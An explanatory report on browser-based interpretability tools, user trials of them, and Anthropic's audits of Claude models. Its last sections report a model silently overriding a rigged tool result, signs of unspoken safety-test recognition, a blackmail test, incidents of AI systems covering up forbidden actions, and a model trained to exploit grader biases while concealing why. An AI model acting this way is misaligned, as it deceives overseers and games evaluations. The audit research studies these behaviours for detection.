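| Neuronpedia: Circuit Tracer | Which features led to the next token? | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | Yes, short ones | Practice in reading graphs; free | Taking the graph for the whole computation |
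| Neuronpedia: Jacobian lens | Which words does each activation point towards? | 36 open models in July 2026 | Yes | Beginner; free | Reading the list as everything the model is processing |
| Neuronpedia: natural language autoencoders | What does this activation contain, in sentences? | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, one small Qwen | Yes | Beginner; free | Believing invented details |
| PatchLens | Does copying this activation change the answer? | GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Careful choice of prompts; open to the public | Generalising from one patch |
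| Transformer Explainer | What are a model's parts, and how does it pick a word? | GPT-2 | Yes | Beginner; free | Expecting current models to behave like GPT-2 |
| ELIA | Which input words and features go with this answer? | OLMo-2 7B | Yes | Beginner; public demonstration | Taking "verified" to mean true of the model |
| Clarity | Which part of the prompt is responsible? | Steerling-8B | Yes, once invited | Invitation needed | Applying its explanation to another model's answer |

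### What Neuronpedia offers

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, whose backers include Anthropic. The site runs the models on its own machines, so users need "no setup and no GPU" (Neuronpedia's *Introduction*). A GPU is the type of chip that runs most language models. Complete beginners may prefer to start with Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a guided introduction on the same site that uses the small model Gemma 2 2B.

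Visitors can search Neuronpedia's more than 50 million features and other stored directions for a label with a particular meaning, or run their own text through a model and see which features respond most. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly and a box for testing new text. A buyer can use the box to check a label such as "missed deadlines" without writing code.

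This check is worth doing because language models write most of the labels. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that an older method labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which gave the labelling model different evidence, labelled the same feature "cities". For another feature, the label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after each strong activation was "8".

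To steer a model, the user picks a feature, sets its strength and runs the model again. The Jacobian lens page also lets users swap one word in the readout for another. When Neuronpedia added smaller models to this page, its staff found it easy to make a swap too strong and had to alter fewer layers to get the intended result. If a strong change turns the reply into nonsense, the user learns little about the feature.

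Circuit Tracer builds an attribution graph from a typed prompt within seconds. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and later added Qwen3-4B, using transcoders from Hanna and colleagues. In August 2025 it accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens, enough for a sentence or two but not for a list of suppliers.

The biggest gap in these graphs is that they do not explain the model's attention. A version added in April 2026 partly fills this gap. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention. Clicking on one shows which features led the model to attend from one token to another. In principle, this could help explain how a model finds a cell in a table, although Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller than the models most offices use.

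The natural language autoencoder page uses verbalisers that Anthropic trained for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Users pick a ready-made scenario, such as one about planning a rhyme, or start a free chat, then click on a token to read a description of its activation. They can also edit the model's replies. In one demonstration, the user changes "cat" to "dog" in a reply and asks for a description of the new word.

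Editing is also a simple way to check a description. If users change only the supplier's country and the new description still mentions the old one, the description is probably unreliable. The page carries a warning that explanations may be incorrect. Each description is also based on only one layer of the model, layer 53 in Llama and layer 41 in Gemma, so a description that leaves out the country doesn't show that the model ignored it.

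### Patching and explaining in the browser

In PatchLens, the user enters two prompts and sees a logit lens grid for each. Dragging a cell from one grid to the other copies that activation, and a third grid shows the result. The models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for research. Lincroft and colleagues describe PatchLens as publicly available, but they left its address out of their paper to stay anonymous during peer review.

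The prompt has to lead to one predictable token. If it ends at a full stop, the model may predict punctuation, and if the answer takes several tokens, the grid shows only a fragment. A buyer would do better with "Renew the contract, yes or no? Answer:" than with a request for a report on Halden. PatchLens copies one activation at a time, so it can't run the sweep over layers and tokens that researchers use to find a pattern. When a patch leaves the answer unchanged, a beginner also has trouble telling whether the result is informative or comes from a badly chosen prompt or a fault in the tool.

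Transformer Explainer is a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the user's browser and displays the model's parts, attention and next-token probabilities. Users can enter their own text and change the sampling settings to see, for example, what temperature does. They can't alter an activation, though, and a model this old and small is a poor guide to how a current assistant would answer a question about a contract.

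*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool built around OLMo-2 7B, an open model. A second AI model explains the tool's charts in plain English or German. One page shows a heatmap of how much each input word influenced each output word. Another compares the prompt's activation with average activations for tasks such as translating or naming capitals, and a third shows an attribution graph. The graph's transcoder has only 512 features per layer, compared with about 16,000 in the one Neuronpedia uses for Gemma 2 2B, which may be why many of ELIA's labels are vague, such as "country-related phrases".

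ELIA also checks its own explanations. The model that writes each explanation lists the claims in it, and software compares them with the data behind the chart. For claims that are harder to compare directly, the same model judges whether they are plausible. Across all types of explanation, 628 of 667 claims (94 per cent) passed.

That figure measures agreement with ELIA's charts, which is a weaker standard than being right about OLMo. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation included a claim that "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the answer "Paris". The checker verified this claim because the influence score for "of" was above a threshold. A high score might show that "of" mattered, but it doesn't show that "of" connected the two words or ensured the answer.

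### What Guide Labs claims for Clarity

All the tools above explain models that were not designed to be readable, but Clarity runs on Steerling-8B, the model with a built-in layer of named concepts. Plant and Guo (2026) launched Clarity in *Introducing Clarity* on 3 June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. Both work for Guide Labs, which makes the model and the platform, and they call Clarity "the first inherently interpretable AI platform".

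Guide Labs mainly claims that users can trace an answer to its sources. According to its *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. On its home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, the company promotes Clarity with the line "Understand which part of the prompt is responsible for the output", which is close to what a buyer would want to know about Halden.

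So far the evidence comes from Guide Labs itself, including its June 2026 technical report. No independent test of Clarity seems to have appeared.

An invited user could test the claim about the prompt without special access. If Clarity highlights the line about late deliveries, the user could delete that line and run the prompt again. The user could then restore it, delete a line that Clarity did not highlight, and run the prompt once more. The first deletion should change the answer more. A dozen records with different highlighted lines would make a fair first test, as long as the user chose them before seeing any results.

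Steerling's design partly guarantees the link to concepts, although a concept's name can still mislead.

The claim about training data is the hardest for a customer to check, because a training document may resemble an answer without having influenced it. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without that document. ELIA similarly searches OLMo's training data for passages close to the prompt, and Eidt and Feldhus say only that these passages may have influenced the response.

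Even if all three claims are true, they apply only to answers from Steerling-8B. A buyer who gets a rejection from another assistant and pastes the same record into Clarity will get an explanation of Steerling's answer, which may differ from the other assistant's.

### A session with one short prompt

Neuronpedia's documentation includes a session that a beginner can follow. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues tested their software with nearly the same sentence, but Lin's version needs no code. The steps below follow his example and add some checks.

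1. In Circuit Tracer, click "+ New Graph", choose Gemma 2 2B and enter the prompt.
2. Starting from "Austin", follow the strongest links back towards "Dallas". Hover over each feature to see its label, and open the pages of the most important ones to test their labels on new sentences.
3. Group the features that seem to do the same job and write down a hypothesis. Lin's was that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then to the idea of a capital, then to Austin.
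4. Before changing anything, write down which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it.
5. Select a group, click to steer it, and record the new answer together with the features and the strength used.

Lin weakened the two middle groups separately. The model answered "Texas" when he weakened the "capital" group, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when he weakened the "Texas" group. He then added a California feature that wasn't in the graph, and the model answered "Sacramento".

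The Sacramento result is the most convincing of the three because the hypothesis predicts that exact answer. When Lin weakens the Texas group, the hypothesis predicts only that the model will stop answering "Austin" and perhaps name another capital. It doesn't explain why the model answered "Albany." Still, the first two results together suggest that the model represents the state separately from the request for its capital, since Lin could disrupt either one and leave the other working. Lin calls his results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, which seems fair for one prompt.

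It would have counted against the hypothesis if the model had still answered "Austin" with the Texas group strongly suppressed, because the model might have had another way of connecting Dallas to Austin. If weakening some unrelated features by the same amount had also removed "Austin", the experiment would have shown only that the model is easy to disturb. Lin doesn't describe a test on unrelated features, so anyone repeating the session should add one, perhaps using features for a sport.

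Users can test whether the hypothesis holds beyond Dallas by changing the prompt. With Oakland in place of Dallas, the graph should contain features for California, as it did when Hanna and colleagues tried this. If the graph went from Oakland to Sacramento without those features, that would suggest the model takes the step through the state only for Dallas.

The record should include failed attempts, because someone who tries ten strengths and reports only the one that produced "Sacramento" has chosen the result after seeing it. The record should also include the model's name, the date and a copy of the output, because hosted tools change.

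### From an open model to a closed assistant

The main practical limit of these tools is that they can't show the activations of the closed assistant a buyer uses at work. Neuronpedia displays some graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic made them for its own research, and visitors can't generate new ones. Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders to investigate Claude Mythos Preview and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the public page covers only open models.

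Findings about one model may not apply to another from the same developer. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but a path through "Texas" in Gemma 2 2B is weak evidence about Gemini, which is far larger and was trained differently. The difference in size is greatest for Circuit Tracer, whose models have about 2 to 4 billion weights. Even if an assistant ran on the model the buyer had inspected, the application might add a system prompt or retrieved documents, and either could change the answer.

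Findings from an open model are still useful as ideas to test on a closed one. Suppose steering a "Germany" feature in Llama changes its answer about Halden. The buyer can then run a paired-input test on the closed assistant, changing only the country. If the assistant's decisions change, the country affects them too, although the buyer won't know whether the assistant uses it in the same way as Llama. If a test with enough records finds no change, the finding about Llama has little bearing on the buyer's work.

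### Confidential text

Most of these tools send the user's text to someone else's computer. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site saves the activation data from certain searches and from steering so it can reload the results without running the model again. It doesn't save one-off tests of a feature. Other users can't browse saved searches and steering runs unless the user shares a link. The site may export explanations and other contributions for researchers, without email or IP addresses, and it offers no warranty.

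The policy dates from 13 January 2025, before Neuronpedia launched Circuit Tracer, the Jacobian lens or the natural language autoencoders. It doesn't mention these tools, so users can't tell from it how long the site keeps a graph or a chat. Saved activations are numbers, but that doesn't make them anonymous, because the site's own autoencoders turn activations back into descriptions of the text.

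The other tools differ in how they handle a user's text. PatchLens sends prompts to the National Deep Inference Fabric, whose terms users would have to check separately, and Lincroft and colleagues logged the prompts that participants ran in their study. ELIA sends its charts, which include words from the prompt, to a second model through another service. Transformer Explainer runs its model in the browser, so it doesn't need to send the text to a server. Anyone invited to use Clarity should ask Guide Labs for its data terms before putting the text of a real contract into the tool.

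For most purposes, the safest option is an invented record with the same structure as the real one. Changing only the supplier's name may not be enough, because an unusual contract value or end date can also identify a company.

A company that has to use real text can run the tools on its own machines, but this starts to require programming. Neuronpedia's code is free to use under an open-source licence, according to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, but installing it takes some command-line work. InterpKit, a newer tool that Lin and colleagues describe as still in early testing, reduces common experiments to one-line commands. Libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight can do far more, including full patching sweeps, but their users need to know how programmers build language models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

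## Trials of interpretability tools with non-specialists

A buyer can now copy an activation or steer a feature without writing any code, but may not understand the result. Researchers have tested several such tools on people with little or no training in machine learning. The trials are hard to compare because they measured different things, including how much people liked a tool, how much they trusted a chatbot and how well they did in a quiz.

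### An interactive tool against a blog and a video

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared a teaching tool they had built with a well-known blog post and a popular video series. They recruited 90 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants worked in varied fields, including health care and finance. All of them wanted to learn how generative AI works but said they didn't understand it. Each person studied one of the three resources for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions.

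Users of the tool answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, significantly more than the blog readers or the video viewers (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an advantage for the tool. The more usual two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.04.

The video's viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers'. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted that they couldn't remember the details for the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding. If the study had measured only self-rated understanding, the video would have seemed about as effective as the tool.

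The tool's clearest advantage over the blog was on a question about temperature and similar settings, which users can adjust in the tool while watching the effects. Scores were comparatively low on the one topic the tool has no interactive controls for. This suggests that the interaction itself helped.

However, the way Cho and colleagues excluded participants weakens the comparison. They removed 38 of the 128, either for rushing or for failing simple questions about the resource they had studied, and those questions differed between the groups. If one group's questions were harder, more of its weaker participants would have been excluded, raising its average. The quiz also covered only how a model is built and picks its words, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing why a model rejected Halden.

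### Scores that fell without any teaching

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, used a larger sample and tested people before and after the tutorials. They assigned each of 605 participants one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the choices built into datasets. Within each topic, some people used an interactive tutorial, some read the same material as a PDF, and some received neither. In the tests, participants read descriptions of an AI system in use, then answered questions about what might go wrong and what would help.

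On the language-model topic, scores fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues, who built PatchLens, think the problem may be how the tutorial represented the model. The tutorial let people blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there, but it did not show any of the model's internal state.

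Neither explanation accounts for the fall in scores among people who had no tutorial. A simpler explanation is that the second set of questions was harder. In the interactive group, the first set was about a model that summarised scientific papers, and the second was about a lawyer who used a chatbot to draft a court document. If the other groups answered the sets in the same order, a harder second set would lower everyone's score, whatever they had learned. Giving half of each group the sets in the opposite order would have removed this problem.

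Participants who took either kind of tutorial became more confident, but with no measured gain in knowledge. In the interactive group for language models, the average self-rating of AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. It rose by 0.15 among the PDF readers and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 among those with no tutorial.

The results for the other topics are also less favourable to interactive teaching than the paper's abstract implies. On the dataset topic, for example, the interactive group improved from 53 to 67 per cent, but the people with no tutorial improved from 46 to 58. After adjusting for starting scores, the PDF readers finished 1 percentage point behind the interactive group across all four topics, and the people with no tutorial finished 4 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

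Zhao and colleagues also compared people's scores on the topic they had studied with their scores on the other topics, and took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the learning had carried over. By that rule, a smaller study would tend to find more carry-over, because small samples produce fewer significant differences. Their better evidence comes from comparing groups on the topics they hadn't studied. People who had used an interactive tutorial scored 14 points higher on those topics than people with no tutorial who had done equally well on their own topic. The tutorial users' 6-point lead over the PDF readers could easily be chance.

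### PatchLens and the meaning of an inconclusive result

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, another interactive tool, by randomly assigning 61 participants to use one or the other. The participants, also from Prolific, had no formal background in AI, although 52 of them used generative AI several times a week. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions, such as why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist.

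The 32 PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and the 29 Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The difference was −1.22 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with a true difference anywhere from almost three questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to a third of a question in favour of PatchLens.

Because the interval includes zero, the trial didn't establish that either tool was better. It didn't establish that they were equally good either. The standard error of the difference was about 0.78, and the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error:

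smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2 questions

"Reliably" here means in four out of five trials. If Transformer Explainer users really could answer 1.5 more questions correctly on average, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect the difference.

To show that two tools are equal, researchers must first choose the largest difference that would not matter. If that is one question out of 13, the whole confidence interval must lie between −1 and 1, but this one extends to −2.78. It would have been too wide even if the two averages had been identical. Narrowing it enough would take roughly 150 participants, about two and a half times as many as took part. Ku's test of instruction styles met this kind of standard.

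The data lean towards Transformer Explainer, but there are several possible reasons. Its users were more interested in learning about AI from the start. One question depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach, and without that question the gap was 0.91. The gap fell to 0.54 when Lincroft and colleagues restored six people they had excluded. They didn't test anyone beforehand or include a group without a tool, so the trial can't show how much people learned from either tool.

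The PatchLens users answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and the other group 67 per cent, yet the PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. The PatchLens users' self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, compared with one objective for the other group.

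One of the largest of these gaps was in distinguishing a confident answer from a correct one. A question in this category asked what a model is doing when it explains its previous answer. The right answer was that it is generating more text, not reporting its internal steps. This is one of the most important points in the quiz for a buyer who asks a model why it rejected Halden.

### Asking one's own questions

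When participants could type whatever they liked, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. In all, the PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, including extensions of the examples, and the Transformer Explainer users ran 27. Nearly all of those 27 just added words to the sentence that Transformer Explainer displays at the start.

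Part of this difference comes from the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own prompts at each stage, while Transformer Explainer already has a sentence on the screen. The number of prompts measures how active people were, which may have little to do with how much they understood.

The content of the prompts is more informative. Many people reused a question from the tutorial with their own material. After an example showing that a model has access only to what is in its context, one participant told the model that their favourite colour was purple and then asked it to name the colour. Another, who had learned that a pattern in the prompt can override known facts, tested this with a sentence about cats made of small mice. A company could apply this by giving its buyers a template to fill in, such as two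 copies of a supplier's record with one field changed.

PatchLens users also reported less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. Of the four measures of experience, only this one had a confidence interval that excluded zero. When asked what was confusing, about a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned technical terms and missing background knowledge (45 per cent against 9). PatchLens teaches few technical terms, so its users may have found it easier partly because they had less to learn.

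Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school. The students used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to an open model with 8 billion weights. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of them found something potentially interesting using their own prompts.

One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the model's intermediate layers. The prompt listed pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student reasonably saw no way to draw a firm conclusion about the model from this. Testing whether "steward" reflects a stereotype would require trying many occupations, reversing the order of the pairs, and counting how often words like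 "steward" appear compared with unrelated jobs.

Others had similar trouble. One student produced more graphs than there was time to look at. Several said they had no opinion of the method, or that they trusted it because of the people running the workshop. Some students became more confident in explaining how a model produces text, while others, mainly those who had started out most confident, became less so. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drops in confidence as a healthy correction. They may be right, but without a test of the students' knowledge, the drops could also be a sign of confusion.

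The students wanted to change the model's internal state as well as observe it, which is partly why PatchLens includes activation patching. But a user who changes "Rome" to "Paris" with a single patch has much the same problem as the student with the pilot.

### Ratings of ELIA

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA, an interpretability tool that explains charts in plain language, on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them novices or intermediate users of language models. Each student used all three of ELIA's analysis pages in a session of about an hour, rated them, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page.

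The students preferred charts they could explore. They gave a three-dimensional map of prompts a median rating of 5 out of 5 for clarity. The heatmap of influential words got a median of 3 for ease of use, the lowest in the study. In interviews, some students said the main attribution graph showed too much at once. Students also often turned to the person running the session for help, which someone using the tool alone at work wouldn't have.

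Novices answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant, and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA helped to close the gap between beginners and experts. But with scores this high, the quiz couldn't show much of a gap even if one existed. With only 18 people, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. No group worked without the explanations, so the questions may simply have been easy.

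### Predicting how a chatbot will behave

The trials so far tested knowledge of how language models work in general, whereas *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked people to predict the behaviour of a particular chatbot. Eighty American participants each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. They predicted how strongly it would show the traits in eight opposite pairs, such as empathetic and unempathetic, then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the prompt.

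Before the chat, 42 of the participants saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted trait scores. The other 38 saw definitions of the traits but no scores. The software calculated the scores from an open model's activation at the last token of the system prompt. Each score measured how far that activation extended in the direction of a trait's vector. The model had 3 billion weights.

The participants' predictions differed from the tool's scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. (The sixteenth, toxicity, never scored above zero.) Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and factual, and less flattering, than the scores indicated. No one rated the chatbots' replies to see whether the predictions or the scores were more accurate.

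How much this matters depends on how good the scores are. To check them, Karny and colleagues had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of strength, and measured how closely the scores followed the requested level. The results are values of R², the share of the variation in the scores that the requested level accounts for:

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
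| Flattery, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Making up facts | 0.34 |

About two thirds of the variation in the scores for making up facts was unrelated to the level requested. The scores probably match the requested levels slightly less well than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average result on the same prompts. The check also shows only that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, not whether the chatbot does it. A chatbot told to be strictly truthful could get a good score for truthfulness and still invent facts, since a small model may not be able to follow the instruction.

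Another difficulty is that the participants and the chart used different scales. A full score on the chart meant the strongest expression of a trait in a set of prompts written to be as extreme as possible, but a participant who predicted 9 out of 10 for empathy may just have meant "very empathetic for a chatbot". Shorter prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant could appear to overestimate a trait just by writing a long prompt. The researchers acknowledge that converting between the scales may have exaggerated the errors.

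The predictions did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, at 0.68 for the empathy scale, so people could tell to some extent which prompts would score higher, even if they got the level wrong. The direction of the errors would matter if it held up, because people who expect too much honesty and too little flattery may rely on a chatbot when they shouldn't. Confirming it would require comparing the predictions with independent ratings of the replies.

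The display changed very little. Participants who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 in the other group, and their chatbots had similar trait scores. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Everyone made their trait predictions only before the display appeared, so the trial can't show whether the display made those predictions more accurate.

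People liked it, however, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. After the chat, they also reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7).

Karny and colleagues conclude that the display significantly increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the seven comparisons involving ratings after the chat, this was the only one with a p-value below 0.05 (it was 0.042). With seven independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would fall below 0.05 about 30 per cent of the time. The group with the display was also slightly more trusting before the chat, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups.

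In its interview *3 Questions* (2026), MIT says the tool "lets everyday users glimpse inside an AI's neural network". This is a fair description of the chart, but the trial didn't establish that the chart helps anyone predict what a chatbot will do.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) extends the same researchers' display to whole conversations. The chart changes with every turn, and a second panel shows how selected traits have risen or fallen. The researchers report that the display improves people's calibration to drift, a shift in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation, for example towards flattery. Better calibration is a more useful outcome than more trust, provided it is measured against the chatbot's behaviour and not just another trait score.

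### Trust and better decisions

The next table shows which outcomes each trial measured.

| Trial | Liking | Trust | Knowledge | Prediction of behaviour | Decisions at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Yes | No | 7 questions | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Questions on written scenarios | No | No |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Yes | No | 13 questions | No | No |
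| Eidt and Feldhus | Yes | No | 9 questions | No | No |
| Karny and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Only before the display | No |

Good results in one column don't guarantee good results in another. The video viewers felt they understood but did worse on the quiz. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their predictions barely improved.

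Trust is willingness to rely on a model, and understanding includes being able to tell when to rely on it. One can increase while the other decreases. For example, a buyer who learns that a model often overlooks notes under a table should trust it less with tables that have notes.

Here is an invented example. A model makes 100 recommendations about suppliers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Buyers use it without any display, with a display that makes them more trusting in general, or with one that helps them spot mistakes:

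| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Display that raises trust in general | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Display that helps to spot mistakes | 76 | 4 | 80 |

Both displays raise the number of accepted recommendations from 60 to 80, and a questionnaire about trust might not show a difference between them. But buyers who use the first display accept four times as many wrong recommendations as buyers who use the second.

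General trust isn't always harmful. Compared with no display, the first display leads buyers to accept 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, which may be worthwhile if mistakes do little harm. If the model were right only 40 times out of 100, the same rise in trust would lead buyers to accept eight more right recommendations and 12 more wrong ones. Whether extra trust helps therefore depends on how reliable the model is and whether people trust it more where it is more reliable. None of the trials in the table compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they trusted.

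Lincroft and colleagues cite three studies of how lessons about AI affect what people do with a model's answers, and the results conflict. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce how often people adopted its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore more of the right ones. This suggests that explaining how a model works does not automatically make people use it better. In 2026, Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses, and Vu and colleagues found that training students to resist misleading answers led them to check more.

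Technical expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Lincroft and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and drew conclusions the methods couldn't support. These were older tools, which estimate how much each part of the input mattered.

Some participants in these trials had jobs in finance or health care, but they did tasks set by the researchers, not their own work. Eidt and Feldhus say researchers still need to study ELIA over longer periods in professional settings.

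A company could run a small trial of its own. It would collect past supplier files for which it now knows the right decision, add a model's recommendation to each, and make sure a fair number of the recommendations are wrong. One randomly chosen group of buyers would use the interpretability tool before deciding. Another would spend the same time changing fields in the records and running the model again. The company would then count how many right recommendations each group accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected. Without the second group, it couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the tool or from the extra time spent on each file.

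## Reports from model audits and from companies

Most accounts of interpretability tools in real use are case reports, usually written by the people who built or sold the tools. The most detailed comes from Anthropic, which examined Claude Opus 4.6 for unwanted behaviour before releasing it.

### English questions and Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic, even when the whole prompt was in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic's investigators, who had access to both the model's activations and its training data, found a likely cause.

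For one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the investigators used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations into short descriptions. These suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The references to Russian began before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, so that word could not have caused them. When the investigators replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

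They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions consistently named the right language well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the autoencoder wasn't naming languages at random.

The cues in the prompts were too slight to justify such a persistent guess, which made the investigators suspect the training data. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the original language and answer in it. The investigators later found training examples that matched this description.

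That discovery is the strongest part of the case. Descriptions of activations often contain invented details, but the training examples exist whether or not the descriptions are right, and the investigators predicted the specific defect before they found it.

The paper doesn't report how many such examples there were, or whether the switching stopped when Anthropic trained a model without them. The examples also don't prove that the model had a belief about the user, since the descriptions may have reflected only the language the model was about to answer in. Anthropic could correct the data without settling that question.

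The fault lay in how Anthropic had assembled its training data, not in the format of a prompt. Suppose an assistant answered the buyer's English question about Halden in German. The buyer could delete the supplier's country and see whether the assistant then answered in English, or add an instruction to use English. But rearranging the record would not reveal the mismatched training examples or remove their effect on the model's weights.

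### Other findings from Anthropic's audits

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the investigators had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem. Anyone with the tool's log could have noticed the discrepancy, but explaining it required access to the activations.

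The investigators also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs in the descriptions for 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. No training document could confirm this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, which should make a model less likely to recognise them as tests. The signs generally became less frequent.

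The method also missed some cases of suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each reply, and even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it. Descriptions that show no suspicion are therefore weak evidence that a model had none.

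Anthropic now prioritizes this kind of investigation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. He also expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### How often an automated auditor succeeds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a benchmark, which, unlike a single case, provides a count of failures. They tested the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit an automatic grader's biases. It had learned of 52 supposed biases from documents about an invented study, and further training had taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason.

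The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the test, use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just find individual habits.

Anthropic reports that agents using the natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audit runs without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85 per cent of runs with the autoencoder still failed.

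Repeating the audit would help. If each run independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

compared with about 0.14 at a success rate of 3 per cent. But an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which of the five reports was right.

The results changed when agents could search the training data. Some could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the invented study. They often searched for "reward model", the technical name for such a grader, and found the documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, and the autoencoder did help them.

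Two of the researchers' choices may have favoured the autoencoder. They applied it at a layer where earlier work had found information about the grader's biases, but someone investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to use. They also extended the marking rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. That seems fair, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it means the success rates can't be compared with those from earlier studies.

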